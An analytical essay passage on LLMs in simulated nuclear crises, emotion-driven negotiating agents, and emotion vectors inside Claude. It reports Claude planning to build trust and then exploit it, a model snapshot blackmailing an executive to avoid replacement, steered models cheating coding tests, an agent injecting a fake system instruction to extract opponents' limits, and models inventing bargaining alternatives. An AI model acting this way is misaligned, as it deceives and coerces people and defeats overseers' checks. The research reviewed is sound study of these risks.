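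In the simulated crises in Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of force. When it took stronger action, it usually went beyond its signal. Payne interprets this as a plan to build trust while little was at stake and exploit it later. Claude sometimes described such a plan. In one passage that Payne quotes, it noted that its opponent expected restraint and wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

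Payne's definition of a match may explain part of the pattern, though. An action matched if it was within 50 points of the signal on a scale that ran up to 1,000 and was hidden from the models. The options at the bottom of the scale are close together, so a leader who announces limited sanctions and then shells the border is 40 points out, which counts as a match. A leader who announces a nuclear test and goes one step further is 100 points out, which does not.

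The software also caused some mismatches. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, an "accident" had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more extreme. The software notified only the model whose action was replaced. There were 46 accidents among roughly 650 actions, and they led to two of the three strategic nuclear wars. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 announced and chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, but Payne's account of the turn lists the action as strategic nuclear war and describes it as a surprise attack.

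*strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make actions more aggressive, and that Payne's totals count these accidents as the models' own behaviour. This is a serious problem for the totals, but it matters less for the models' stated reasons, which they wrote before any accident changed their choice.

### The rationality of irrationality

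Schelling argued that people can gain by binding themselves, and a reputation for being out of control can have a similar effect. Suppose a rival would gain 10 by seizing a province and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. The rival knows that a sane leader would never start such a war over a province, so it can ignore his threats. But if it thinks the leader is unstable enough that an invasion carries a 2% risk of war, it expects to lose 20 to gain 10, and stays out. Strategists call this "the rationality of irrationality", also known as the madman theory, which Richard Nixon promoted.

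The argument works only if the danger depends on what the rival does. If the leader is just as likely to start a war after the rival backs down, backing down gains the rival nothing. *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a talk abstract from the business school CEIBS, similarly argues that a reputation for madness makes threats more credible but credible commitments to peace harder to make.

The historical evidence mostly suggests that leaders do not benefit from seeming mad. In *Crazy like a Fox?*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus used news reports to measure which leaders others thought were mad. She found that this reputation was correlated with weaker general deterrence and sometimes with worse outcomes for leaders in crisis bargaining. Leaders who seem mad may provoke challenges for other reasons, but these findings do not support the idea that seeming mad usually helps.

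### Gemini's pose

Gemini described unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." In another, it claimed to know when it was "performing for the cameras" and when it was making a "cold-blooded move".

Much of this language came from the prompt. The briefing for Beta's leader describes him as unpredictable, dramatic and "ultimately calculating", and gives his decision style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated almost word for word. One of the quotations Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's thinking comes from Claude, which was playing the same leader.

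The briefing does not fully explain the models' "madman" pose. When Gemini played Alpha, whose leader is cautious and deliberative, it planned to exploit the "madman" image that an accident had given it. GPT-5.2 had the same idea after an accident of its own. Payne also notes that each model's general style persisted whichever side it played. Comparing how often Gemini wrote about unpredictability as Alpha and as Beta would show how much of its pose was role-play.

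Even if the pose was Gemini's own, it differs from an emotion that commits someone to act. An enraged leader would rather strike than back down, but one who performs rage can stop as soon as continuing would do too much harm, and a rival who realises this can call his bluff. Gemini's private notes describe someone who has kept the option of backing down.

Faked anger can backfire when others see through it. But Gemini's opponents had no face to study and could not read its private notes, so they had to judge it by its words and moves. A faker can convince others there by doing something truly reckless, but then it runs the same risks as a real madman.

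Gemini did not play the madman very consistently. It did less than it had announced about as often as it did more, so its opponents had as much reason to suspect a bluff as to fear an outburst. Of the 285 explicit threats Payne counted of the form "if you do this, I will do that", GPT-5.2 made 241, Claude 34 and Gemini only 10. Gemini also won 4 of its 12 games against other models, the fewest of the three.

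Gemini was the only model to deliberately choose strategic nuclear war. It did so on turn 4 of a game in which the prompt said that whoever struck first would probably survive. Given that prompt, this was a calculated choice rather than an emotional outburst. Its stated reasons were that its opponent was preparing to attack and that time was running out.

A state could bind itself by letting a machine decide whether to retaliate. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But the machine would have to stick to its instructions, and the models in these games made a new decision every turn.

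Payne's games also leave out the purest commitment problem in nuclear strategy, which is whether a country would still retaliate after an attack had destroyed it. A game ends as soon as one side wins enough territory, so a defeated model never has to decide whether to take revenge.

### Threats and concessions

Payne reports that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of the 285 explicit threats (27%). In one count, they backed down after only 4 of the 28 turns in which a model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield.

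These figures are weaker evidence against threats than they seem. The other 73% includes opponents who stayed at the same level, which counts as success if the threat was meant to stop them from going further. The figures also lack a comparison with turns on which nobody made a threat. If opponents de-escalated after only 15% of those turns, threats would have nearly doubled the rate.

Credibility made little difference to whether opponents de-escalated, which is the more awkward result for the commitment theory. Payne found that GPT-5.2 often failed to carry out its threats, while Claude usually escalated after giving a warning. Yet opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's. Claude made only 34 threats, so the true difference could be larger.

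The rules also discouraged giving in, because a model lost territory if it chose a milder action than its opponent but not if it matched the opponent's escalation. They rewarded being the first to use a nuclear weapon, because until someone did, a threat to destroy cities counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times (6.9% of actions). Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they treated every concession as ruinous for their reputation. The prompts encouraged them to treat concessions this way. In one scenario, for example, allies had said that they would reconsider their security commitments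 if the leader backed down. Feigning irrationality cannot win concessions from opponents who never make any, but showing that the models would refuse to concede even when they should would require a game in which conceding was sometimes the best move.

Payne also argues that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides were highly credible, and they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and ended the game by turn 7. This argument rests on one game per model, and the other two games do not support it. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond a warning that they were considering nuclear weapons. The two copies of Gemini had the lowest credibility and reached the nuclear level soonest, on turn 1. The three games also used different scenarios. Payne also draws a more modest conclusion, that credibility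 can embolden or restrain depending on what each side believes the other is committed to.

### Deadlines and memories

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne attributes the four losses to GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint, from which opponents learned that they could safely push it further.

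This restraint was not a binding commitment either, because it ended when the expected outcomes changed. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 decided to use a nuclear weapon because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it won. An attack on the last turn could still gain territory and decide the game, so this was not unprofitable retaliation.

The deadline may not have caused the whole change. The scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming prompts, including one in which the enemy planned to overthrow the government and another in which it was about to launch a nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate them. With only 21 games, a few different results could also have changed the findings.

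Payne's harness also gave the models a selective memory. They saw the opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, but if the opponent took a nuclear action that went far beyond its signal, that action stayed on a separate list of betrayals for longer. Each betrayal's listed strength fell by about 15% per turn, leaving about a fifth after ten turns. Payne based this rule on research about human memory. If a model stayed hostile long after a betrayal, the list could be the reason, just as the relationship labels could be in Diplomacy.

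### Later tests

Several studies later in 2026 examined similar questions in different settings, but none repeated Payne's tournament. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, multiple-choice questions about what a real country should do in a crisis. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The models had no opponent to outbid and no territory to win, which may be why nuclear use was much rarer than in Payne's games.

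Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in this test, giving the same answer all five times to 72% of the crisis questions, compared with an average of 43%. It was also the model that most often recommended no escalation. Payne tested a different model, but this result suggests that playing the madman is not a fixed trait of Google's models.

Models can also be inconsistent without any strategic purpose. For 42% of the crisis questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although it had no opponent to mislead. Some of Gemini's mismatched signals could likewise be random variation that it later described as a plan.

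The models' choices also seemed to vary with the leader they were advising. On average, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% of the time for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may reflect real differences in policy. Still, the results show how much a model's apparent temperament can depend on whom it is prompted to represent.

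A model's disposition to launch a nuclear strike can depend even on the language it reasons in, so an opponent could hardly rely on it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models to choose the last move against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. In another test, with an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

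More realistic scenarios may also produce less extreme results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, describes hundreds of simulated conflicts involving the United States, China and sometimes Russia. Nuclear use was usually limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage.

Threats may fail because opponents have no chance to respond to them. In the strategy game described in *Age of LLM* (2026), 78% of matches in the main set ended in a nuclear launch, but the paper attributes the lack of deterrence largely to the game's mechanics. It proposes adding an early warning so that a player who detects a launch can respond in kind. Payne's games have a similar problem, because a model sees its opponent's signal only after both have acted. Showing the signals before the models choose their actions would test whether a threat can change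 an opponent's choice.

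## Negotiating agents instructed or trained to show emotion

In ordinary commercial bargaining, the main threat is to walk away. People often take anger as a sign that someone will carry out that threat, and proposers in some experiments offered more to responders who looked angry. Companies such as Walmart and Maersk already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). When both sides are language models, either could produce an angry message on request, so it is less obvious that anger should win concessions.

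### Anger on instruction

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) had pairs of agents haggle over 350 real products, from $6 groceries to a $12.5 million property. The same model played both buyer and seller, and the seller's cost and the buyer's budget were private. Each agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) assigned it one of five emotions or none. An angry agent received the label "ANGER", an order to show it throughout, and advice to "respond firmly; resist aggressive discount requests; reinforce value." Luca and colleagues treat the emotion as an instruction and do not assume the models feel anything.

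The results below are averages over GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old models.

| Buyer's emotion | Bought | Walked away | Ran out of rounds | Average discount when buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 17.4% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 59.1% | 34.5% | 10.0% |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 55.7% | 31.2% | 8.0% |
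| None | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 10.1% |

The deal rates are low partly because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was 20% below the seller's cost, to test whether agents would refuse an impossible deal. In the other half, the buyer's budget was 20% above the retail price. Agents that followed their instructions could therefore reach a deal in at most half of the negotiations.

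Anger did not help buyers. If a failed negotiation counts as saving nothing, happy buyers saved an average of 2.9% of the retail price, neutral buyers 1.3%, fearful buyers 0.6% and angry buyers practically nothing. Angry buyers did just as badly when the prompt contained only the emotion label, so the advice to resist discount requests, which suits a seller better than a buyer, was not the cause.

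Sellers cut their prices faster for angry buyers, by 12.7% of the retail price per round compared with 6.3% for neutral ones. But negotiations with angry buyers lasted 6.1 rounds on average, compared with 10.6 for neutral ones, and if sellers make their biggest cuts early, the average cut per round will be higher in shorter negotiations. Luca and colleagues also seem to have averaged the cuts in dollars, so the 30 properties affect the average far more than the other 320 products.

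Angry sellers gave an average discount of 7.8%, compared with 16.0% for neutral sellers, but closed only about half as many deals. Happy sellers gave a discount of 9.6% and closed nearly as many deals as neutral ones, so agents could limit discounts without anger.

Happy buyers bought most often with all five models, and angry buyers bought in at most 0.9% of negotiations. The size of the effects varied by model. Angry buyers running on GPT-4o mini bought about once in 12,600 negotiations. With DeepSeek-R1, fearful buyers bought even less often than angry ones.

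### Learning which emotion to show

An agent given a fixed instruction to be angry stays angry whether the last offer was good or bad. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent to choose an emotion at each turn and translate it into a bargaining move. The main task is a debt negotiation.

They began by having a language model negotiate against itself 8,000 times, with one side showing emotions picked at random from a list of 28. The same model also graded each of that side's messages, and a formula scored each whole negotiation:

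score = Σ w × (other side's concession − own concession) + 2 for a deal, or − 2 for a breakdown

The formula measures concessions as shares of the initial gap, and the weight w shrinks as the negotiation goes on. Suppose a creditor wants repayment in 30 days and the debtor wants 90. If the debtor moves to 75, conceding 25% of the gap, and the creditor moves to 36, conceding 10%, the creditor's score rises by 0.15w.

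A program called the selector then learned from these records which emotion to show in each situation. It uses a form of Q-learning that needs no new negotiations, and it chooses emotions with:

probability of an emotion ∝ exp(β × (Q − V))

Here Q is the estimated value of showing that emotion now, V is the value of the situation, and β controls how strongly the selector favours better options. If β is 1 and one emotion's Q is 1 point higher than another's, the selector picks the higher-valued emotion about 2.7 times as often.

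Next, a small language model learned to express the chosen emotion in words by imitating the best quarter of the recorded messages. A final round of training made it more likely to write messages graded above average and less likely to write those graded below average.

In 20 new debt scenarios, the trained agent scored 72.2 out of 100 on a measure that counts a failed negotiation as zero. The same small model without training scored 8.8, and the larger model that had generated the records scored 5.0. But agents that showed emotions at random scored 40.6. Much of the gain therefore did not require a well-chosen emotion.

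Emotion also seems to have affected how often the agents reached a deal more than how much the deal was worth. When Long and colleagues removed the emotions from both training and negotiation, the share of successful negotiations fell from 90% to 50%, and the overall score fell to 38.4. The average value of a successful deal fell only from 80.2 to 76.7. If displayed emotion worked mainly as a threat, it would probably have improved the terms more than this.

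The gains were smaller or absent elsewhere. In a disaster-rescue task, the fully trained agent scored 30.0, compared with 37.9 for the untrained small model. In the debt task, the trained agent did well against two large models that were not used in its training but scored only 13.3 against a very small one. Its skill seems to depend on how a particular kind of opponent responds.

Long and colleagues observe that choosing anger does not by itself produce a credible refusal. An agent told to sound angry may write a firm rejection, an ultimatum it cannot justify, or a complaint followed by a concession, so they train the wording separately from the choice of emotion. Better wording makes a refusal sound credible without making the agent any more likely to carry it out. The training even discourages the agent from doing so, because a breakdown lowers the score by 2 and the grader penalises messages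 likely to cause one. Emotional commitment also requires a disposition that persists, but the selector chooses again at every turn and can drop the anger as soon as another emotion looks more profitable.

### Choosing emotions during the negotiation

*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes an earlier system that needs no advance training. Three programs each recommend an emotion to the negotiating agent. One uses a table of payoffs for pairs of emotions, one is a Q-learner, and one uses a language model to judge what would be psychologically plausible. A fourth program weights their recommendations by how reliable each has been. In debt negotiation with GPT-4o mini, this raised the success rate from 90% to 100%, but the average outcome rose only from 14.5% to 14.8%, well within the margin of error.

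The researchers also had GPT-5 judge whether agents' offers matched the emotions they displayed. In a disaster-rescue task against pushy opponents, EmoMAS agents showed the chosen emotion 95.6% of the time, but their offers matched it only 78.6% of the time. For agents that used only the payoff table, offers matched 64.7% of the time. A counterpart that relied on the displayed emotion would often have misjudged the offer.

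When opponents made threats in a surgery-scheduling task, an ordinary agent's success rate fell from 86% to 70% and its outcome from 85.7% to 66.7%. The two fell by similar amounts, which suggests that the threats mostly ended negotiations and did little to improve the opponent's terms.

Threats seemed to work better when students used them against a household robot negotiating their bedtime. The robot's success rate rose from 60% to 76%, but its outcome fell from 57.3% to 2.2%, assuming both tests used the same scale. It did just as badly against students who pleaded or invoked deadlines, so it may have been giving in to any kind of pressure.

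### Warm and dominant agents in a tournament

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a tournament in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o mini. The agents met in about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Another model rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and competitiveness).

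The researchers estimate that raising warmth from 0 to 100 increases the chance of a deal from about 55% to 73% in the chair sale and from 57% to 73% in the other two negotiations. Dominance did not significantly affect the chance of a deal.

In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, a fully warm agent earned about 61 points less per deal than a cold one, when a typical deal was worth about 1,800. A fully dominant agent earned about 41 points more than a submissive one. But when failed negotiations are included, the warm agent earned about 259 points more than the cold one, and dominance had no significant effect. In the chair sale, neither style significantly changed how much an agent earned.

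These are correlations between prompts and results, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written prompts that were better in other ways. One of the coldest agents, named "Loser", had the prompt "Be the worst negotiator possible". Dominance also differs from anger, since an agent can press hard while staying polite.

The agent closest to an angry negotiator was "The Art of the Deal", which scored 100 for dominance and 0 for warmth. Its prompt called for personal attacks and ultimatums, and told it to "Bluff if needed, and make them fear you're willing to walk away." MIT Sloan reports that the other agents routinely walked away from it, and that it struggled to earn much because so many of its negotiations failed. An agent called "Therapist 2.0", which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, did well by building rapport and using what it learned to press for a better deal.

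Ruthlessness may work better against an opponent with very poor alternatives. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, suggests that warmth may matter less in this situation because such an opponent may keep negotiating however badly the other side behaves.

Toughness also made little difference in a market for real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees and made 186 deals in the main run. Agents whose owners had asked for aggressive bargaining were no more likely to sell an item and paid no less when buying. They sold items for about $6 more, but almost all of that increase came from higher asking prices. Another employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. It described wiping away a tear over a broken folding bike and bought it for $65.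 In a parallel run with a weaker model on the selling side, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for it.

### What a free display can reveal

If showing anger costs nothing, agents that would never walk away can show it as easily as those that would. The ultimatum game over 10 euros shows how quickly this ruins the signal. A proposer should offer 4 euros instead of 1 only if the chance that the responder would refuse 1 is above a third. Suppose a quarter of responders are committed to refusing and all of them show anger. If a share x of the others imitate them, the chance that an angry responder is committed is:

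0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75x)

This stays above a third only while x is below two thirds. If more than two thirds of the others imitate anger, proposers do better by ignoring it. If they all do, a responder who shows anger is no more likely to refuse than any other.

Frank argued that perfectly imitating an emotion takes people a lot of time or resources, as mimicry does for butterflies, and badly faked anger can backfire. A language model, however, has no face to control and can write an angry message as easily as a calm one. Models also bluff without sounding angry. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that some models, most often OpenAI's o4-mini, made up claims about the alternatives they had if the negotiation failed.

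A model may react to such displays anyway because it has learned how people respond to anger. The sellers in *Deal Me Maybe* did not learn from one negotiation to the next, so their expectations about whether angry buyers would leave must have come from training or the prompt. Developers also train models to be polite and accommodating, which the EmoDistill paper describes as a weakness in negotiation. A concession to an angry agent may therefore be a habit learned from human text rather than a judgement about that agent.

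The habit could still be accurate if the angry agent has learned a matching habit of refusing after it expresses anger. An experiment in which Liu and colleagues had models pay to punish unfair divisions provides some evidence of this. The more unpleasant a model rated its feelings, the more it punished. The correlation was 0.73 for o3-mini and 0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.19 for people. Unlike the angry buyers, these models chose their own ratings. But nobody gave them a reason to bluff, and they may have acted to match what they had just written. A single line in a prompt can break the link between expressed emotion and action, as the instruction to bluff in "The Art of the Deal" was meant to do.

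Some agents can learn an opponent's limits despite the emotion it displays. The agent that earned the most for itself in the tournament sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and assured them that it would not see the answers. An agent that falls for this reveals how far it will go, so it can no longer use an angry tone to hide a bluff.

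### Telling a bluff from a commitment

The most direct test is whether agents that show anger walk away more often. *Deal Me Maybe* offers some evidence that they do, since angry buyers walked away from 87% of negotiations and neutral buyers from 57%. Negotiations in which no deal was possible do not explain this difference. Even if angry buyers walked away from all of those, they must also have walked away from at least 74% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible. Neutral buyers bought in about 31% of the latter, so they walked away from at most 69%.

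However, buyers may not have chosen some of these exits. A separate model classified each reply and ended the negotiation if it labeled the reply a rejection of the deal. Its labels matched those of human readers on only 76% to 84% of angry buyers' replies. It could have labeled "absolutely not" a final refusal when the buyer was still haggling.

Walking away more often is also not enough to make anger useful. A threat works only if giving in prevents the punishment, and these buyers left almost regardless of what the seller did.

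A better experiment would end each negotiation with a final offer that the buyer must accept or refuse. Suppose an item retails for $100 and the buyer can spend $120. Some buyers would get a final offer of $100 and others $80. A bluffing buyer would accept both prices as often as a calm one. A committed buyer would refuse $100 more often but accept $80. A buyer that refused both would be acting out anger without using it to bargain.

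Researchers could test the seller separately by having another model rewrite a calm buyer's messages in angry language. If the seller conceded as much to these messages as to messages from a buyer that would actually leave, it would be responding to the wording alone.

A buyer that passed the final-offer test might still only be following an instruction to act angry. To rule this out, researchers would have to leave emotion out of the prompt, have the seller make an insulting first offer, and check whether buyers that responded angrily were more likely to refuse the final offer.

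## Emotion representations inside a language model

Researchers can change a model's internal activity directly, rather than telling it to act angry, and see how it behaves. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model since replaced by newer ones.

### Finding a direction for an emotion

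As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that go with particular emotions. They chose 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "guilty" and "desperate", and had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every word, about 205,000 stories in all. They then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion they calculated:

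emotion vector = average activity for that emotion's stories − average activity across all emotions

In a toy model whose activity is just two numbers, if that activity averaged (3, 1) over angry stories and (1, 1) over all stories, the "angry" vector would be the difference, (2, 0). Sofroniew and colleagues also removed from their vectors the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. Researchers can measure how far the model's activity points in a vector's direction, or steer the model by adding some multiple of the vector to its activity.

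The vectors for fitting emotions also activated on text that Claude had not written. The "angry" vector activated on a message about a coworker who took credit for the user's work, and the "guilty" vector on one about a forgotten birthday. Another test varied only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

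*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) sorted similar stories by averaging a fixed vector for each word, ignoring word order and context. This crude method picked the right emotion out of 12 for 41–51% of stories, compared with 8% for random guessing, although the stories never named the emotion. Stories about grief share a vocabulary even without the word "grief", so reading an emotion from a model's activity is weak evidence that the model represents anything more than word associations. The painkiller test is more informative because averaged word vectors can't explain the model's response to the dose. They also have no bearing on the results of steering experiments.

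In one steering experiment, Claude chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

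### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes an experiment in which Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. Claude learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs, though the released version rarely does.

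The "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the executive. It returned to normal once the model went back to ordinary emails. Steering with "desperate" raised the blackmail rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports extremes of 72% with more "desperate" and less "calm", and 0% with the reverse. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, as if the model had become less hesitant.

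Anger had a less regular effect. A moderate amount made blackmail more common, but a large amount led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

### A threat has to wait

Like a threat to walk away, blackmail works only if giving in prevents the punishment. Suppose exposure would cost the executive 10 and keeping the old system would cost him 4. The model will publish the secret with probability r if he replaces it and s if he does not. Giving in lowers his expected loss from exposure by 10(r − s), so he gives in when:

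10(r − s) > 4, which means r − s > 0.4

If the model would publish only after a refusal, r is 1 and s is 0, so he gives in. If it publishes straight away, r and s are both 1, and he replaces it because he has nothing left to protect.

The formula from the frustration model, own payoff − k × other player's payoff, shows how more anger can turn a threat into an attack. Here k combines temper and blame. Suppose that staying in service is worth 10 to the model, that blackmail would certainly work, and that blackmail and exposure both violate scruples worth 12. If the model does neither, both sides get 0. The other two options are worth:

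- blackmail: 10 − 12 + 4k = 4k − 2
- exposure: 10k − 12

The model does nothing if k is below 1/2, blackmails if k is between 1/2 and 5/3, and publishes the secret if k is above 5/3. This matches the pattern in the experiment, although there is no evidence that Claude calculates anything like it.

In the ultimatum game, a hot temper can't make a responder act too early, because there is nothing to refuse until the proposer makes an offer. A blackmailer, however, can carry out the threat before the victim has chosen, so it needs enough restraint to wait as well as enough anger to follow through. Commitment theorists usually emphasise the anger because, in their standard examples, the order of moves already prevents the angry player from acting too early.

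Strong steering may also have damaged Claude's ability to plan. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. Claude was not impaired to that extent, since it could still expose the affair, but it may have failed to account for the consequences.

The blackmail rates also count only the threats the model makes, without testing whether it would carry them out. A commitment problem arises after the executive refuses, when publishing the secret can no longer prevent the replacement. Researchers could extend the scenario past the refusal and check whether moderate anger makes the model carry out a threat it would otherwise drop.

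### Desperation that leaves no trace

Anthropic's coding experiments suggest that a model's text can be a poor guide to its internal state. The tasks had requirements that no honest solution could meet, but the model could pass the tests by cheating. Steering against "calm" made the model cheat more and write outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering with "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical.

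This weakens Koliofotis's argument that the outward sign of an emotion is tied to the behaviour it causes. An internal state could change Claude's behaviour with no visible sign, so someone who saw only its messages could miss the state. Anthropic proposes monitoring the vectors for early warnings of bad behaviour. A developer could then see what the other side in a negotiation could not, but the readings could make a threat more credible only if the developer shared them. Anthropic also warns that training a model not to express emotion may leave the representation in place and teach the model to hide it.

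### Local representations and lasting grudges

The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the passage the model is reading or about to write. While Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to reflecting Claude's own role when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity as a mood would.

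Earlier text can still affect which emotion representations are active. In one test, a user said that their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described the same anniversary party. In the model's later layers, the difference carried over into the identical sentences about the party. Just before the reply, the "happy" vector was much more active when the marriage was going well. A language model can use earlier tokens as it processes new ones, so it can keep track of an emotion without representing it continuously.

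A betrayal recorded in the prompt could therefore activate the model's representation of anger each time the model reads it, and deleting the record should end the effect. This fits the repeated games in which researchers restored cooperation by rewriting the record of past rounds. A person can forget the details of an injury and still resent whoever caused it, but in a model like this the anger representation would probably not stay active without the record.

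Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that the representations influence behaviour, but argues that character also requires continuity over time, so that emotional episodes build up into a history. Lacking this continuity is a serious obstacle to revenge, which may come months after the injury. It matters less in the ultimatum game, where the responder only has to be angry at the moment of the offer. The tendency to react to an insult can outlast any single reaction because it is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training and normally fixed afterwards.

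### Inherited from human text

Anthropic traces these representations first to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text written mostly by people. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and a character who feels guilty makes different choices from one who feels vindicated, so representing emotions improves the predictions. In later training, the model learns to play an assistant. Developers can't specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so where they haven't, the model may draw on what it has learned about human behaviour.

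That later training made the vectors for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and those for intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) supports the first part of this account. Hollowell repeated the extraction on a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. As in Claude, the main difference among the emotion vectors was between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Positions along this axis correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude.

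This origin differs from the evolutionary one that Frank proposed for people. A language model can acquire emotional patterns by copying human text, even if they have never helped it in a negotiation. Later training could strengthen or weaken them for unrelated reasons, such as making the assistant pleasant to talk to.

### Mixed results on open models

The arrangement of the vectors has replicated better than the effect of steering on behaviour. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found the pleasant–unpleasant axis in two smaller open-weight models, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. A second axis, for emotional intensity, was much weaker and depended on which model had written the stories.

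*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, also repeated the blackmail experiment, with 100 runs in each condition. *Gemotions* reports these blackmail rates:

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Less "calm" | 91% |
| More "desperate" | 89% |
| None | 86% |
| More "calm" | 82% |

The rates fall in the expected order, but with 100 runs each, even the gap between 82% and 91% could be due to chance. The high starting rate left little room for an increase, but that does not explain why steering toward "calm" lowered it by only 4 points. Stronger steering might have had a larger effect.

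The same project found that "vengeful", "spiteful" and "stubborn" formed a separate group from "angry" and "furious". This split resembles the difference between anger over an offer and a lasting desire for revenge. The project did not steer the model with either group, so it is unknown whether a "vengeful" vector would make the model wait for the victim's answer, which strong anger did not do.

Smaller models are less predictable. In *Under Pressure* (2026), adding a "pressure" vector raised the probability of taking a shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7% in a model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered it from 15.8% to 11.8% in one with 0.8 billion. The test used only four prompts. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine models, but the measured effects ranged from under 20 to over 7,500.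 Most of that range came from differences in how the models' activity is spread out, so a bigger number does not mean a stronger emotion.

Some researchers have steered models in the games used to study commitment. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested steering toward emotions in ultimatum, trust and prisoner's dilemma games, among others. The steering changed the models' choices, but the effects were often unstable and sometimes opposite to those in people. The models may not have been in the intended emotional state. In a separate check on Qwen2.5 models, steering one layer at a time at a typical strength made "anger" the model's top description of its own state at 20 of 88 layers, and "fear" at none. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that stronger steering of Qwen3-32B changed transfers in a trust game more, but cautions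 that it did not show the effect was specific to an emotion.

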